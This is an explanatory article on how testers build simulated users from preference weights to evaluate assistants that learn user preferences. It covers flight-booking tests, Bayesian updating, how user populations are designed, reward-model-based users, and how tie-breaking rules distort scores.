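# Simulated users defined by preference weights as a test of assistants that learn what people want

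## What a user made of preference weights is, and why testers use one

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and chooses or answers by a stated rule. Researchers use these programs to test how well assistants, which today are mostly large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), work out what somebody wants. In the simplest design, everything the user wants is defined by a short list of numbers. Each number is a weight on one measurable property of the options, such as the price of a flight or its duration. The testers choose the weights and hide them from the assistant. Because the testers know the weights, they can calculate what the user would pick from any set of options and mark each recommendation right or wrong.

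Nobody can do this with a real person, because nobody has a list of that person's preference weights. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with prenatal testing, where the right advice depends on how a woman feels about miscarriage, a child with Down's syndrome and several other things. The classic way to measure such feelings is to ask the person to imagine having a limiting health condition, and whether they would take a drug that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies p until the answer changes. That value of p is the person's utility for living with the condition, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for a cure. But the result depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values, people answer least reliably near the point where their answer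 changes, and different techniques give very different results for the same person. The prenatal problem also had 108 conceivable outcomes, more than 70 of them realistic. Chajewska and colleagues judged it "virtually impossible" to determine a person's exact utility function.

A tester who works with real people can't be sure what they want. People sometimes choose carelessly, and their descriptions of themselves may not fit their choices. If the assistant's guess disagrees with what a person chooses or says, either could be wrong. The tester does know what an invented user wants, having set that user's preference weights, but this doesn't show whether the assistant's guesses about real people are right.

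### The arithmetic of one choice

The notation here follows the flight-booking test in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). A *feature* is a measured property of an option, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each flight in that test has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant normally reads an ordinary description, such as "16 hr 6 min", while the program that plays the user works with the rescaled number, here 0.9. The list of feature values for an option o is φ(o).

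The *preference vector*, written θ, holds one weight per feature. A negative weight means that the user prefers low values of the feature, a positive weight means that the user prefers high values, and a weight of zero means that the user does not care. The *utility* of an option is each feature value times its weight, summed:

r(o; θ) = θ·φ(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + … + θₙφₙ(o)

Qiu and colleagues call this quantity a reward, a term from reinforcement learning. The few options shown together in one round form an *option set*, and a *choice rule* determines which one the simulated user picks, based on their utilities. The simplest rule is to pick the option with the highest utility, with some provision for ties and, in some designs, for mistakes.

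Take a user with a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration, and 0 on departure time and stops, who faces three flights:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | (−1 × 0.1) + (−0.5 × 0.5) = −0.35 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | (−1 × 0.7) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = −0.80 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | (−1 × 0.3) + (−0.5 × 0.3) = −0.45 |

The user picks A. All three utilities are negative because this user has only dislikes, but only their order affects the choice. A is the slowest of the three flights, and the user dislikes slow flights. Compared with C, though, A is 0.2 lower on price, which raises its utility by 0.2, and 0.2 higher on duration, which lowers its utility by only 0.1. With these weights, the user will accept two units of extra duration for every unit off the price. An assistant that sees only the pick cannot yet tell whether the user likes cheap flights or long ones.

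### How a test runs

In each round, the user and the assistant see the same options. The assistant recommends one, and the user says whether the recommendation was right and, if not, which option it prefers. Qiu and colleagues run five rounds with each of 624 simulated users, showing three flights per round.

After each round, the testers score the assistant on 100 new option sets by counting how often its recommendation matches the user's pick. Because the sets are new, remembering flights from earlier rounds doesn't help. The testers don't tell the assistant the answers, and they score it in a separate branch of the conversation, so nothing from the scoring carries over into the next round. Using 100 sets removes most of the effect of luck, which matters because a blind guess among three flights is right a third of the time.

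Scoring after every round also lets testers distinguish an assistant that learns from one whose assumptions happen to fit the user. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, note that language models often fall back on simple rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant like that can do well on users who want cheap flights, but its score will not rise from round to round because it learns nothing from their picks. In one pass through the test, the assistant sees five of the user's picks and the testers score 500 recommendations. Few real travellers would sit through 500 further choices so that those recommendations could be scored.

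Once the form of the user is fixed, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, determines how much an assistant should learn from one pick. The rule needs a *prior*, the probability of each possible preference vector before the pick, and a *likelihood*, the probability that a user with that vector would have made the pick. Multiplying the two for each vector and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each vector after the pick. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

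Suppose only four users are possible, all equally likely, and none cares about departure time or stops. The user picks flight A from the set above.

| Weights (price, duration) | Would pick | Prior | Likelihood of A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.5 | A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −0.5, −1 | C | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

One pick rules out half the candidates, but the bargain hunter and the lover of long flights remain equally likely. If the next option set has a cheap short flight and an expensive long one, these two users will choose differently, so the pick will show which of them is being simulated. The likelihoods here are all 0 or 1 because these users never err and no options tie for first place. A language model under test is not given such a table and need not reason this way. The calculation shows what the evidence supports, and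 testers can compare the model's recommendations with it.

### From decision analysis to flight booking

The weighted sum is much older than language models. It belongs to multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa laid out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The theory was meant to help real people decide. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney considers disputes in which several groups want different things and usually weigh the pros and cons informally. A utility function puts each group's preferences into numbers that an analyst can work with. Adding up separate parts also means asking people far fewer questions. Chajewska and colleagues point out that in the prenatal problem, a sum of smaller functions could need only 27 numbers, while a full table of outcomes has 108. This reduction depends on the assumption that how someone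 feels about one group of attributes does not depend on the rest.

Market researchers, who estimate preference weights from people's answers, also worked in reverse and used weights to simulate people. In conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods, respondents judge or choose among product descriptions, and analysts estimate how much each product feature is worth to them (its "partworth"). Testing an estimation method requires respondents whose partworths are known in advance. Cattin and Punj (1984), in *Factors Influencing the Selection of Preference Model Form for Continuous Utility Functions*, simulated data from a "true" utility function with varying amounts of error to study when an analyst should fit a straight line, a curve or a separate value for each level of a feature. A preference vector like the one in the flight test is the straight-line case.

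Twenty years later, Toubia, Hauser and Simester explained in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that they used artificial respondents because this let them control the true partworths, "which are unobserved in studies with actual consumers." They drew each respondent's partworths from a normal distribution and had the respondent choose among four products. Respondents were more likely, but not certain, to choose products they valued more. The researchers could then make respondents more or less consistent and more or less alike, which they could not do with real shoppers, and see which way of choosing survey questions best recovered the true partworths. Their own method, which adapts the questions to each respondent's earlier answers, did particularly well when respondents differed a lot and answered accurately. They also called such experiments only a first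 step, since whatever the simulation holds fixed is an assumption about people.

Around 2000, AI researchers began studying how an assistant should learn a user's preferences, a problem they called preference elicitation. Chajewska and colleagues treated a new patient's utilities as unknown and estimated a prior over them from other patients' utility functions. Their program asks whichever question is expected to improve the decision most, updates on the answer, and stops once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small enough. They had 51 utility functions from pregnant women, estimated the prior from four fifths of them, and tested the program on the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. These test users were partly real and partly artificial, since their utilities came from real women but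 the recorded numbers were then treated as their true preferences.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing if no single answer would change its recommendation, even when two or three answers together would reveal a much better option. His program plans the whole series of questions. It models the user as having a hidden utility vector that never changes and giving wrong answers at a fixed rate, 3 per cent in his experiments. Apart from the errors, this user is almost the same as the simulated user of the flight test.

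The letter θ and the word "reward" come from robotics, where researchers wanted machines to infer a person's goals by watching what the person does. This technique is called inverse reinforcement learning. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, applied it to flight booking and inferred people's goals from their words as well as their actions. They gave each flight eight features, drew preference weights at random, and paid people online to play either the traveller, who knew the weights, or the assistant, who did not. The travellers typed requests such as "one stop that is short". Qiu and colleagues reused the task, but cut it to four features in the main experiment and replaced the human traveller with the choice rule alone.

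The method also works outside travel. In *PREF-XAI* (2026), the options are if-then rules that explain a machine-learning model's output, and the features are qualities such as a rule's complexity. The simulated user gets a random weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, rescaled so the weights sum to 1, and ranks the explanations by utility. The learning program has to recover the ranking without seeing the weights.

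### Personas and recorded choices

Testers now often build a simulated user another way, by telling a language model whom to play. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) gives the example of a home assistant that controls thermostats, fans and blinds. Fifty invented Californians each came in four versions: comfort-first or keen to run the air conditioning less, and either forthcoming with details or silent until asked. Three language models each played all 200 characters on two tasks. Such a user can hold a conversation, which a list of weights cannot do by itself. But "comfort-first" doesn't specify how many degrees of comfort are worth an hour of cooling, so the language model has to settle each trade-off as it comes up, and a tester cannot calculate beforehand what the character ought to prefer. Two models may also play the same character differently. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*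 (2026) cross-checked characters played by one model against two others to catch major inconsistencies. A preference vector with a fixed choice rule needs no such check, because any computer gets −0.35 for flight A.

*AcCoRD* (2026) combines the two designs. A language model plays a shopper or traveller, and its instructions list the user's preferences and the conditions for revealing each one. The simulated user reveals some preferences only when the assistant asks directly, and others only when the assistant happens to mention the relevant attribute. Some of these preferences also have a numerical satisfaction score, which the simulated user never discloses.

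A recording of real choices, by contrast, captures actual human behaviour, including lapses of attention. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose a flight from each of five option sets, and used those choices in place of a simulated user's. But the recordings can't show what any of these people would have chosen from a sixth set. The researchers turned the 500 recordings into 2,000 interactions by shuffling the order of the rounds, but each interaction still contains the same five answers as the recording it came from.

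## Choosing the features, their levels and the population of users

To build simulated users, testers first choose the features and how many values, or levels, each feature can take. Then they choose which preference vectors the users can have and how common each vector is. These choices determine whose preferences the test covers, sometimes in ways that are easy to overlook. The flight test is small enough to count all the possibilities.

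### The 624 travellers

Qiu and colleagues give departure time, duration and price 11 evenly spaced levels each, from 0 to 1, and give the number of stops three levels. This makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 different flights and more than ten billion sets of three, so the supply of new option sets is effectively unlimited. Each of a user's four weights is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 5⁴ = 625 preference vectors. The researchers exclude the vector of four zeros, which describes a user indifferent between all flights, and use the other 624 equally often.

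| Kind of user | Number | Share of 624 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers cheaper flights | 250 | 40% |
| Prefers dearer flights | 250 | 40% |
| Does not care about price | 124 | 20% |
| Wants cheaper, shorter flights with fewer stops | 40 | 6% |
| Wants dearer, longer flights with more stops | 40 | 6% |
| Cares about all four features | 256 | 41% |
| Cares about only one feature | 16 | 3% |

Half of the users who care about price want to pay more. Only about one user in sixteen has the preferences most people would guess, and just as many have exactly the opposite ones.

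Some of the 624 vectors describe the same traveller, because doubling every weight doubles every utility and leaves the order of the flights unchanged. For example, a user with four weights of −0.5 chooses exactly like a user with four weights of −1. The same goes for any vector made up only of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, because its double is also in the population. There are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 such vectors, so the population contains 624 − 80 = 544 distinct users, 80 of whom appear twice. These 80 give weights of equal size to all the features they care about. They make up 15% of the distinct users but 26% of the population, so an average over all 624 vectors gives them extra influence.

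Qiu and colleagues note the equivalence when they measure how far each user's preferences lie from those a language model predicts. They first divide the weights by "their sum", presumably meaning the sum of their absolute values. Dividing four weights of −1 by their plain sum, −4, would reverse that user's preferences, and the method would fail for a user whose weights sum to zero.

The scale of the weights also affected how the researchers picked a smaller sample of 48 simulated users for a comparison in which 720 people played the assistant. They grouped the weight vectors by distance from the origin (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. Two users who make the same choices can therefore end up in different groups. For example, the vector with four weights of −1 lies at distance 2, and halving every weight moves it to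 distance 1 without changing the user's choices.

All this holds for users who always pick the best option. If users make more mistakes when two options are close in utility, doubling a user's weights widens the gaps and makes that user more reliable, so users with the original and doubled weights no longer behave alike.

### What a weight of 0.5 means

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its feature. Suppose durations run from 2 to 18 hours and prices from $100 to $900, and a user has a weight of −0.5 on duration and −1 on price. An extra hour is 1/16 of the duration scale, so it lowers the user's utility by 0.5/16 = 0.03125. An extra dollar is 1/800 of the price scale, so it lowers utility by 0.00125. The user will therefore pay up to 0.03125/0.00125 = $25 to save an hour.

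Suppose the testers then add some expensive flights, so that prices run up to $1,700, and rescale price to between 0 and 1 again. An extra dollar now changes the rescaled price by only 1/1,600, and the same preference vector describes someone who will pay $50 to save an hour. This user would take a flight that is an hour shorter and $40 more expensive, which the original user would turn down.

The choice of weights also limits how users can trade one feature for another. When a user cares about two features, one weight is half, equal to or double the other. On the first price scale, users who dislike both long and expensive flights will therefore pay at most $25, $50 or $100 to save an hour, and the population includes no one whose limit is $10 or $300.

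The number of levels also affects how much a feature influences the choice. One extra stop changes the stops feature by 0.5, as much as five steps of price. If all levels are equally common, the standard deviation of the stops feature is 0.41, compared with 0.32 for the other three, so the same weight has more influence when it is on stops. Having fewer levels also produces more ties.

The 3,993 flights include every combination of levels, so a nonstop flight is as likely to be cheap as expensive. When features vary independently, it is harder for an assistant to succeed with the wrong weights. *PREF-XAI* gives an example with correlated features. Its simulated user had a weight of 0.114 on a rule's support (the share of cases the rule fits) and only 0.003 on its confirmation (how strongly the rule's conditions point to its conclusion). From the user's ranking of ten rules, the program estimated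 these weights as 0 and 0.180 respectively. It gave weight to the wrong quality, but the two tend to rise and fall together, so its predicted ranking of 15 rules differed from the true one by only three swaps of adjacent rules.

### Adding features

With n features and the same five weights, there are 5ⁿ − 1 users. Qiu and colleagues also run versions of the flight test with two to eight features, adding arrival time, layover duration, cancellation policy and number of bags to the original four. Two features give 24 users and eight give 390,624. They sample at most 1,000 users for each version, enough to include every user in versions with up to four features but only about one in 390 in the eight-feature version. Repeated users become rarer as features are added, falling from a third of the two-feature population to less than 2% of the eight-feature one.

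The hotel version returns to four features. Distance to downtown and price have 11 levels each, while rating and amenities have five each, which makes 3,025 hotels. The 624 users again include every combination of likes and dislikes, so 250 of them prefer hotels with worse ratings.

### Weights that sum to one

Many designs rule out such users by allowing no negative weights and making the weights sum to 1. The smallest example is *PersonalizedRouter* (2025), a system that chooses which language model should answer a user's query. Its simulated users have only two weights, one for performance and one for cost. In both the small and the large experiment, the performance weight ranges from 0.2 to 1, so no user cares only about cost. The small experiment has nine users. The large one has 1,000, but its steps of 0.001 allow only 801 different performance weights, so at least 199 users must have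 the same weights as another user.

Fixing the sum of the weights removes duplicate users whose weights differ only in scale, since (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) cannot both occur. It also means the testers must decide in advance whether more or less of each feature is better. In *PREF-XAI*, for instance, every user dislikes complex rules, and users differ only in how much they dislike them.

Testers still have to decide how to draw the weights, and "uniform" can mean several things. *PREF-XAI* draws random weights evenly between 0 and 1 and rescales them, which it presents as a way to avoid bias toward particular criteria. This method treats all the criteria alike, but it greatly favours users who care moderately about many things. With 12 criteria, the chance that one weight exceeds the other eleven combined is 1/11!, or about one in 40 million. If every list of 12 weights summing to 1 were equally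 likely, the chance would be 12/2¹¹, or about one in 170. A test that used only the first population would practically never include a user with one overriding concern.

### Even populations and realistic ones

Qiu and colleagues call their even population a simplifying assumption, since some preferences, such as the one for cheaper flights, are more common among real travellers. The advantage of an even population is that an assistant gains little by guessing what people usually want. Before any interaction, the researchers asked two of the language models what users would prefer. The answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured cheap, short and early flights. Those from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, mostly indicated no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. Gemma's match rate, the share of option sets in which it recommended the flight the user would pick, fell by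 about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between the rescaled vectors for the user's preferences and for Gemma's answers. Gemma would therefore score higher on a population made up mostly of users who fit its answers, without being any better at learning preferences.

On the other hand, 40% of the simulated users in a uniform population like paying more. If such people are rare in reality, an assistant could raise its score a lot by serving them better, yet be hardly more useful. An ideal assistant for real travellers should also start by assuming that a user probably prefers low prices, and a test with a uniform population would penalise it for that.

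That penalty may be modest. Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma, each to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant with a different prior, and tested them all on the uniform population. After five rounds, the match rate was 76% with a uniform prior, 71% with a prior taken from Gemma's own expectations, and 66% with a prior that reversed those expectations. Untrained Gemma's match rate was 37%, so training with the reversed prior still added 29 points, while the mismatch lost 10.

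A population's shape matters more when a program carries over what it learned from one user to the next. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built such a program, which shows each user pairs of options and learns from their picks. In a simulation with eight features, they tried four kinds of population:

- two, four or eight fixed types of user
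- a cloud of users scattered around a common centre
- a cloud that varies mainly along two directions
- a "null" population with no shared pattern

The program beat its rivals most clearly when there were a few fixed types of user, and least clearly in the first kind of cloud. In the null population, learning from earlier users raised avoidable regret (the utility lost by not knowing users' preferences perfectly) by 13% compared with treating each user separately, unless a built-in check switched the learning off. Testing only fixed types would have shown the benefit of this learning but not the risk. Puech and colleagues also discarded any simulated world in which users disagreed about the best option on fewer than 5% of questions, because personalisation can't be tested on a population that agrees on nearly everything.

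### Users made from reward models

A traveller can name the features of a flight, but it is harder to list everything that makes one person prefer a particular chatbot answer. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, use the scores of ten reward models instead. A reward model is a program that learns from human comparisons to score how good an answer is, and different reward models have somewhat different tastes. The utility of answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of the ten scores:

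R(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + w₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

Anyone can create a new user by drawing ten new weights. The dataset has 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from leading language models of the time. The researchers wanted answers of similarly high quality, so that the choice between them would depend on taste.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly each user spreads the weight. The sum of the squares of a user's weights measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 1 for a user who follows a single reward model and 0.1 for a user who weighs all ten equally. Its average across the population is (α + 1)/(10α + 1).

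| α | Average sum of squared weights | What users are like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | Nearly all follow one reward model |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Most lean heavily on one or two |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | More mixing, still uneven |
| 10 | 0.11 | Nearly everyone weighs the ten alike |

Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 users at each of the first three values of α. At 0.01, users clustered tightly around the ten reward models, so the population had little more variety than ten users would. As α rose, users' preferences became more alike.

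Zollo and colleagues compared these users with a population of 500 personas, for which a reward model scored answers according to written character descriptions. One answer won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts with the personas, but on only about half with the weighted users. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were some weighted user's favourite, compared with about 30% for the personas. This second comparison somewhat favours the weighted users, because there are twice as many of them and so more chances to include a supporter of an unpopular answer. Users who chose at random would disagree even more, so the variety does not show that the weighted users are realistic. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people, and offer them as a challenging setting for developing methods.

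A PersonalLLM population also has majority and minority tastes, even though the testers treat the ten reward models alike when drawing weights. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to study programs that predict which of two answers a user prefers. Predictions were more accurate for users with more common preferences. One personalised method, GPO, was right 80.6% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 88.8% for the majority group and 34.0% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures imply that only about 15% of the test cases came from the minority, which is why overall accuracy stayed high. Zhao and colleagues' own method raised minority accuracy to 75.0% and majority accuracy to 91.1%. These results suggest that testers should report results for rare users separately, even when they want a realistic population.

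### Features learned from data

Another approach is to learn the features from people's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, object to dimensions chosen in advance, such as demographics, personality or writing style, because sorting people into groups can miss differences within each group. Their method takes comparisons from many users and learns a small set of scoring functions, together with each user's weights on them. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For a new user, the method keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes a few comparisons.

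Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, do much the same but allow negative weights. They also point out that when features are learned, different sets of functions and weights can produce exactly the same choices. For example, weights of 3 and 1 on functions f and g give the same utility as weights of 2 and 1 on f + g and f − g, because 2(f + g) + (f − g) = 3f + g. No amount of choice data can show which of these weights the user "really" has. A weight on price, by contrast, has a plain meaning once the price scale is known.

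Learning the functions that Shenfeld and colleagues use requires several people to judge the same pairs of answers. Few datasets of human choices include such overlap, so many of the experiments used simulated users. The researchers wrote down seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, and gave every user traits from two different attributes. With 21 pairs of attributes and four combinations of traits for each pair, this makes 84 users. A language model then chose answers on each user's behalf. To find out what the learned functions measured, the researchers showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each one and asked it for a label. In that experiment, the functions largely recovered attributes that the researchers had put into the data, with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

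The list captured something that real people cared about. Shenfeld and colleagues used the functions learned from the 84 simulated users to adapt GPT-4o's answers to 28 volunteers, estimating each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer to the standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). On another dataset, with 40 choices per user, using more than six functions improved accuracy little, because each new function adds a weight to estimate from the same number of choices.

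Testers who use larger or learned spaces give up an exact standard of comparison. With 624 vectors, a program can check every one against every pick and calculate the posterior exactly. Continuous weights allow infinitely many vectors, so *PREF-XAI* works from a sample of 10,000 that fit the user's ranking. Puech and colleagues approximate the posterior with bell curves. In Qiu and colleagues' web-shopping test, where users want things like a machine-washable shirt or a twin bed with drawers, the space of possible wants is so large and hard to specify that they do not build a Bayesian assistant. They instead use a language model trained directly on the shopping task, which shows what one training method can achieve but not the best result the evidence allows.

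A small, hand-made feature space is good for testing whether an assistant learns as much as it should from each choice a user makes. Reward models and learned functions are better for testing whether a method works on complicated preferences, though testers may not be able to explain what a given user wants.

### When a feature is missing

In the flight test, users can care only about the features the researchers chose. Even the eight-feature version leaves out the airline, which was part of the earlier task by Lin and colleagues. Participants in that task typed requests such as "anything but american", but they were conveying weights the researchers had assigned, so their requests are not evidence of what real travellers want.

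Leaving a feature off the list does no harm inside the test, because the same list defines both what the user wants and what the assistant sees. With a real traveller, it can mislead the assistant. Suppose a traveller has a weight of −1 on price and 1 on free cancellation, and chooses between a flight priced at 0.2 without free cancellation and one priced at 0.6 with it. The utilities are −0.2 and 0.4, so the traveller picks the more expensive flight. An assistant that sees only the prices will conclude that this person likes expensive flights. It probably won't notice the mistake, because when weights can be positive or negative, some preference vector fits almost any single choice.

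Lin and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much missing information about some features can reduce accuracy. They calculated the match rate of a program given the exact values of some of a user's eight weights and no information about the others. On new sets of three flights, the program matched the user 43.0% of the time with one known weight, 51.5% with two, 60.2% with three and 64.7% with four. Even with half the weights known exactly, it recommended the wrong flight more than a third of the time. The loss would be smaller if the missing features mattered less than the known ones, or if a known feature could stand in for a missing one, as confirmation did for support.

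Puech and colleagues offer a second measure, from a tutoring test. Their simulated students are characters played by a language model from written profiles, so their wants are not confined to a list of features. The researchers then describe each student with seven weights, one for each of six teaching styles and one for a score of how well a style suits the question. On each question, the tutor shows two answers in different styles. Even with the best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, the tutor removed only 81% to 85% of the avoidable regret that comes from showing random pairs. Some of the remaining regret reflects the language model's own inconsistency, since its choice can change with the order of the answers. The rest comes from wants that the seven features do not capture. Always showing each student the same best pair of styles, which ignores how well a style suits the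 question, removed 66% to 76%. Including that feature therefore added 9 to 15 percentage points.

Asking people what matters to them could uncover missing features, but only if those features can be added to the list. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) took typed descriptions from Lin and colleagues' travellers and had GPT-4 mark each of the eight features 1 or 0, according to whether the description concerned it. A traveller's request for more legroom would not be recorded, because legroom is not one of the eight.

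## How the user picks: ties, indifference and mistakes

A simulated user that picks the option with the highest utility needs a rule for ties, because two or more options can share the highest utility. If testers want the user to be fallible, they also need to decide how often it errs and in what way. These decisions limit how well any assistant can score and affect what it can learn from each pick.

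### How often options tie

Ties in the flight test have two causes. First, weights can be zero. A user who cares only about stops is indifferent between all nonstop flights, whatever they cost. Second, price and duration have only 11 levels each, so different combinations often give the same utility. For example, a user with a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration gives a utility of −0.5 to a flight with price 0.3 and duration 0.4, and also to one with price 0.4 and duration 0.2. Such ties would almost never happen if price and duration could take any value.

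Qiu and colleagues have the user pick at random among the tied flights. An assistant that knows the user's weights perfectly can still only guess which one that will be. Suppose the testers draw three flights independently, with all levels equally likely, for a user who wants only to minimise stops. The three flights can have 27 equally likely combinations of stops. One flight is the sole best in 15 of them, two flights tie for best in nine, and all three tie in the remaining three. The highest match rate anyone can expect is therefore

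15/27 + (9/27 × 1/2) + (3/27 × 1/3) = 41/54, or about 76%.

In the other 24% of cases, the testers mark a faultless recommendation wrong.

The same calculation works for any single feature with m equally common levels. The best option ties in 3/(2m) − 1/(2m²) of option sets, and ties lower a perfectly informed assistant's match rate by 3/(4m) − 1/(12m²). For a hotel rating with five levels, ties occur in 28% of sets and the maximum match rate is 85%. For a yes-or-no feature, the figures are 62.5% and 65%. Users who care about several features have fewer ties, because more features have to balance exactly.

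| What the flight user cares about | Sets with a tie for best | Highest expected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only | 44% | 76% |
| Price only | 13% | 93% |
| Price and duration equally | 9% | 95% |
| Price twice as much as duration | 6% | 97% |
| Average over all 624 users | 5% | 97% |

Ties therefore explain little of the average assistant's shortfall. Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian assistant had a match rate of 81% after five rounds, and ties account for less than three of the 19 missing points. But the effect is large for a few users. A tester who compared match rates user by user might wrongly conclude that travellers who care only about stops are hard to understand. Their preferences are simple, and only their choices among tied flights are unpredictable. Counting any of the tied flights as correct would avoid this problem.

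### What the assistant learns from each tie rule

When the user breaks ties at random, the pick is not evidence of a preference between the tied flights. But the assistant cannot see that there was a tie. If it recommends a cheap nonstop flight and the user picks an equally liked but expensive one, the user reports that the recommendation was wrong, and the assistant may conclude that the user likes high prices. False clues like this point in all directions and roughly cancel out over many rounds, but they may not over only five.

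Another rule is to take whichever tied option comes first in the list. Testers can adopt this rule by accident, because the argmax function in NumPy, a Python library, returns the first of several equal maximums. With three flights, a user who cares only about stops would then pick the first flight 52% of the time, the second 30% and the third 19%. An assistant that always recommended the first flight, without reading the descriptions, would match this user's choice 52% of the time instead of the 33% expected by chance. If an assistant gradually learned to favour the first flight, its score could rise over the rounds, and testers might mistake this for learning about preferences. Shuffling the flights would not help, since the user would still favour whichever tied flight came first.

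Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, used a fixed order in a different kind of test. A simulated teacher watches pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and reports which it prefers, and the program controlling the robot has to learn from these answers what the teacher wants the robot to do. The error-free teacher prefers the first clip only if its total reward is strictly higher, so exact ties always go to the second clip. This probably did little harm, because each total is the sum of many finely varying numbers and two totals are rarely identical. The same rule would matter much more in the flight test because its levels are coarse. Puech and colleagues also settle some ties by a fixed rule, but only to pick the best option when they calculate regret. This doesn't affect the regret, because tied options have the same utility.

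Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can break ties unintentionally. Take a user with a weight of −1 on both price and duration, and compare a flight with price 0.1 and duration 0.2 with one that has price 0.3 and duration 0. Both have a utility of exactly −0.3. But most programs store decimals in a binary form that cannot represent these numbers exactly, so they calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. The program therefore ranks the second flight slightly higher and never uses the random tie-break. The user takes the shorter, more expensive flight every time, which gives the assistant reason to conclude, wrongly, that duration matters more to this user than price. If the program had instead calculated the 0.3 by multiplying 0.1 by three, it would have made the same rounding error on both flights, and they would still tie. Testers can avoid the problem by working in whole numbers. In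 this example, doubling every weight and multiplying every level by ten makes both utilities −6.

A test can also let the user answer "equal". If the user gives this answer only for exact ties, it is very informative. Suppose the user sees only the two flights from the first example. One has a price of 0.3 and a duration of 0.4, the other has a price of 0.4 and a duration of 0.2, and they are otherwise alike. They tie only if the user's weight on price is exactly twice the weight on duration, or if both weights are zero, so "equal" leaves only 74 of the 624 preference vectors. If the user has to pick one flight instead, the pick rules out only the 275 vectors that favour the other flight and leaves 349.

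One of Lee and colleagues' teachers calls two clips equal whenever their total rewards differ by less than a set threshold. The learning program treats this answer as a preference of 0.5 for each clip, so training pulls its estimates for the two clips together, whereas a forced choice would push them apart. Another teacher skips the question when both clips fall below a minimum standard, somewhat like a traveller who wants none of the flights on offer. On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, learning programs did better with these two teachers than with the error-free teacher, who always chose. This may be partly because a forced choice between two almost equally good, or equally useless, clips trains the program to give weight to differences that hardly matter.

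*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead discards ties. It estimates a user's weights on between 16 and 29 qualities of a text from choices between pairs of texts, then uses the weights to blend specialised versions of a language model. Discarding ties prevents arbitrary picks from misleading the method, but it also loses the information that the user was indifferent. It also understates how much feedback was collected, because the researchers count only the comparisons they keep. If they report 100 comparisons, the user may have judged considerably more.

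### Ties in the likelihood

An assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has to take the tie rule into account. Consider two equally likely hypotheses about a user. Under hypothesis A, the user cares only about having few stops. Under hypothesis B, the user cares only about a low price. The user picks the first of these flights:

| Flight | Price | Stops | Best under A? | Best under B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
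| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Tied | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | Tied | No |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | No | No |

A user who cares only about stops (A) would have picked flight 1 half the time, and a user who cares only about price (B) would always have picked it. The likelihoods are therefore 1/2 for A and 1 for B, which rescale to probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. In general, if k options tie for best under a preference vector and the user breaks ties at random, each tied option has likelihood 1/k.

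An assistant can easily mishandle ties in two ways. If it counts a tie as fully consistent with the pick, both likelihoods are 1, the probabilities stay at 1/2 each, and it learns nothing from any number of similar rounds. With the correct likelihood, five such picks in a row would reduce the probability of A to 1/33. If the assistant instead counts a tie as inconsistent with the pick, it rules out A for good after one round, which is a serious error when A is true. A user who cares only about stops has a 95% chance of meeting at least one tie for best in five rounds, and the assistant would then exclude the user's real preferences. For a user who cares only about price, the chance is 51%.

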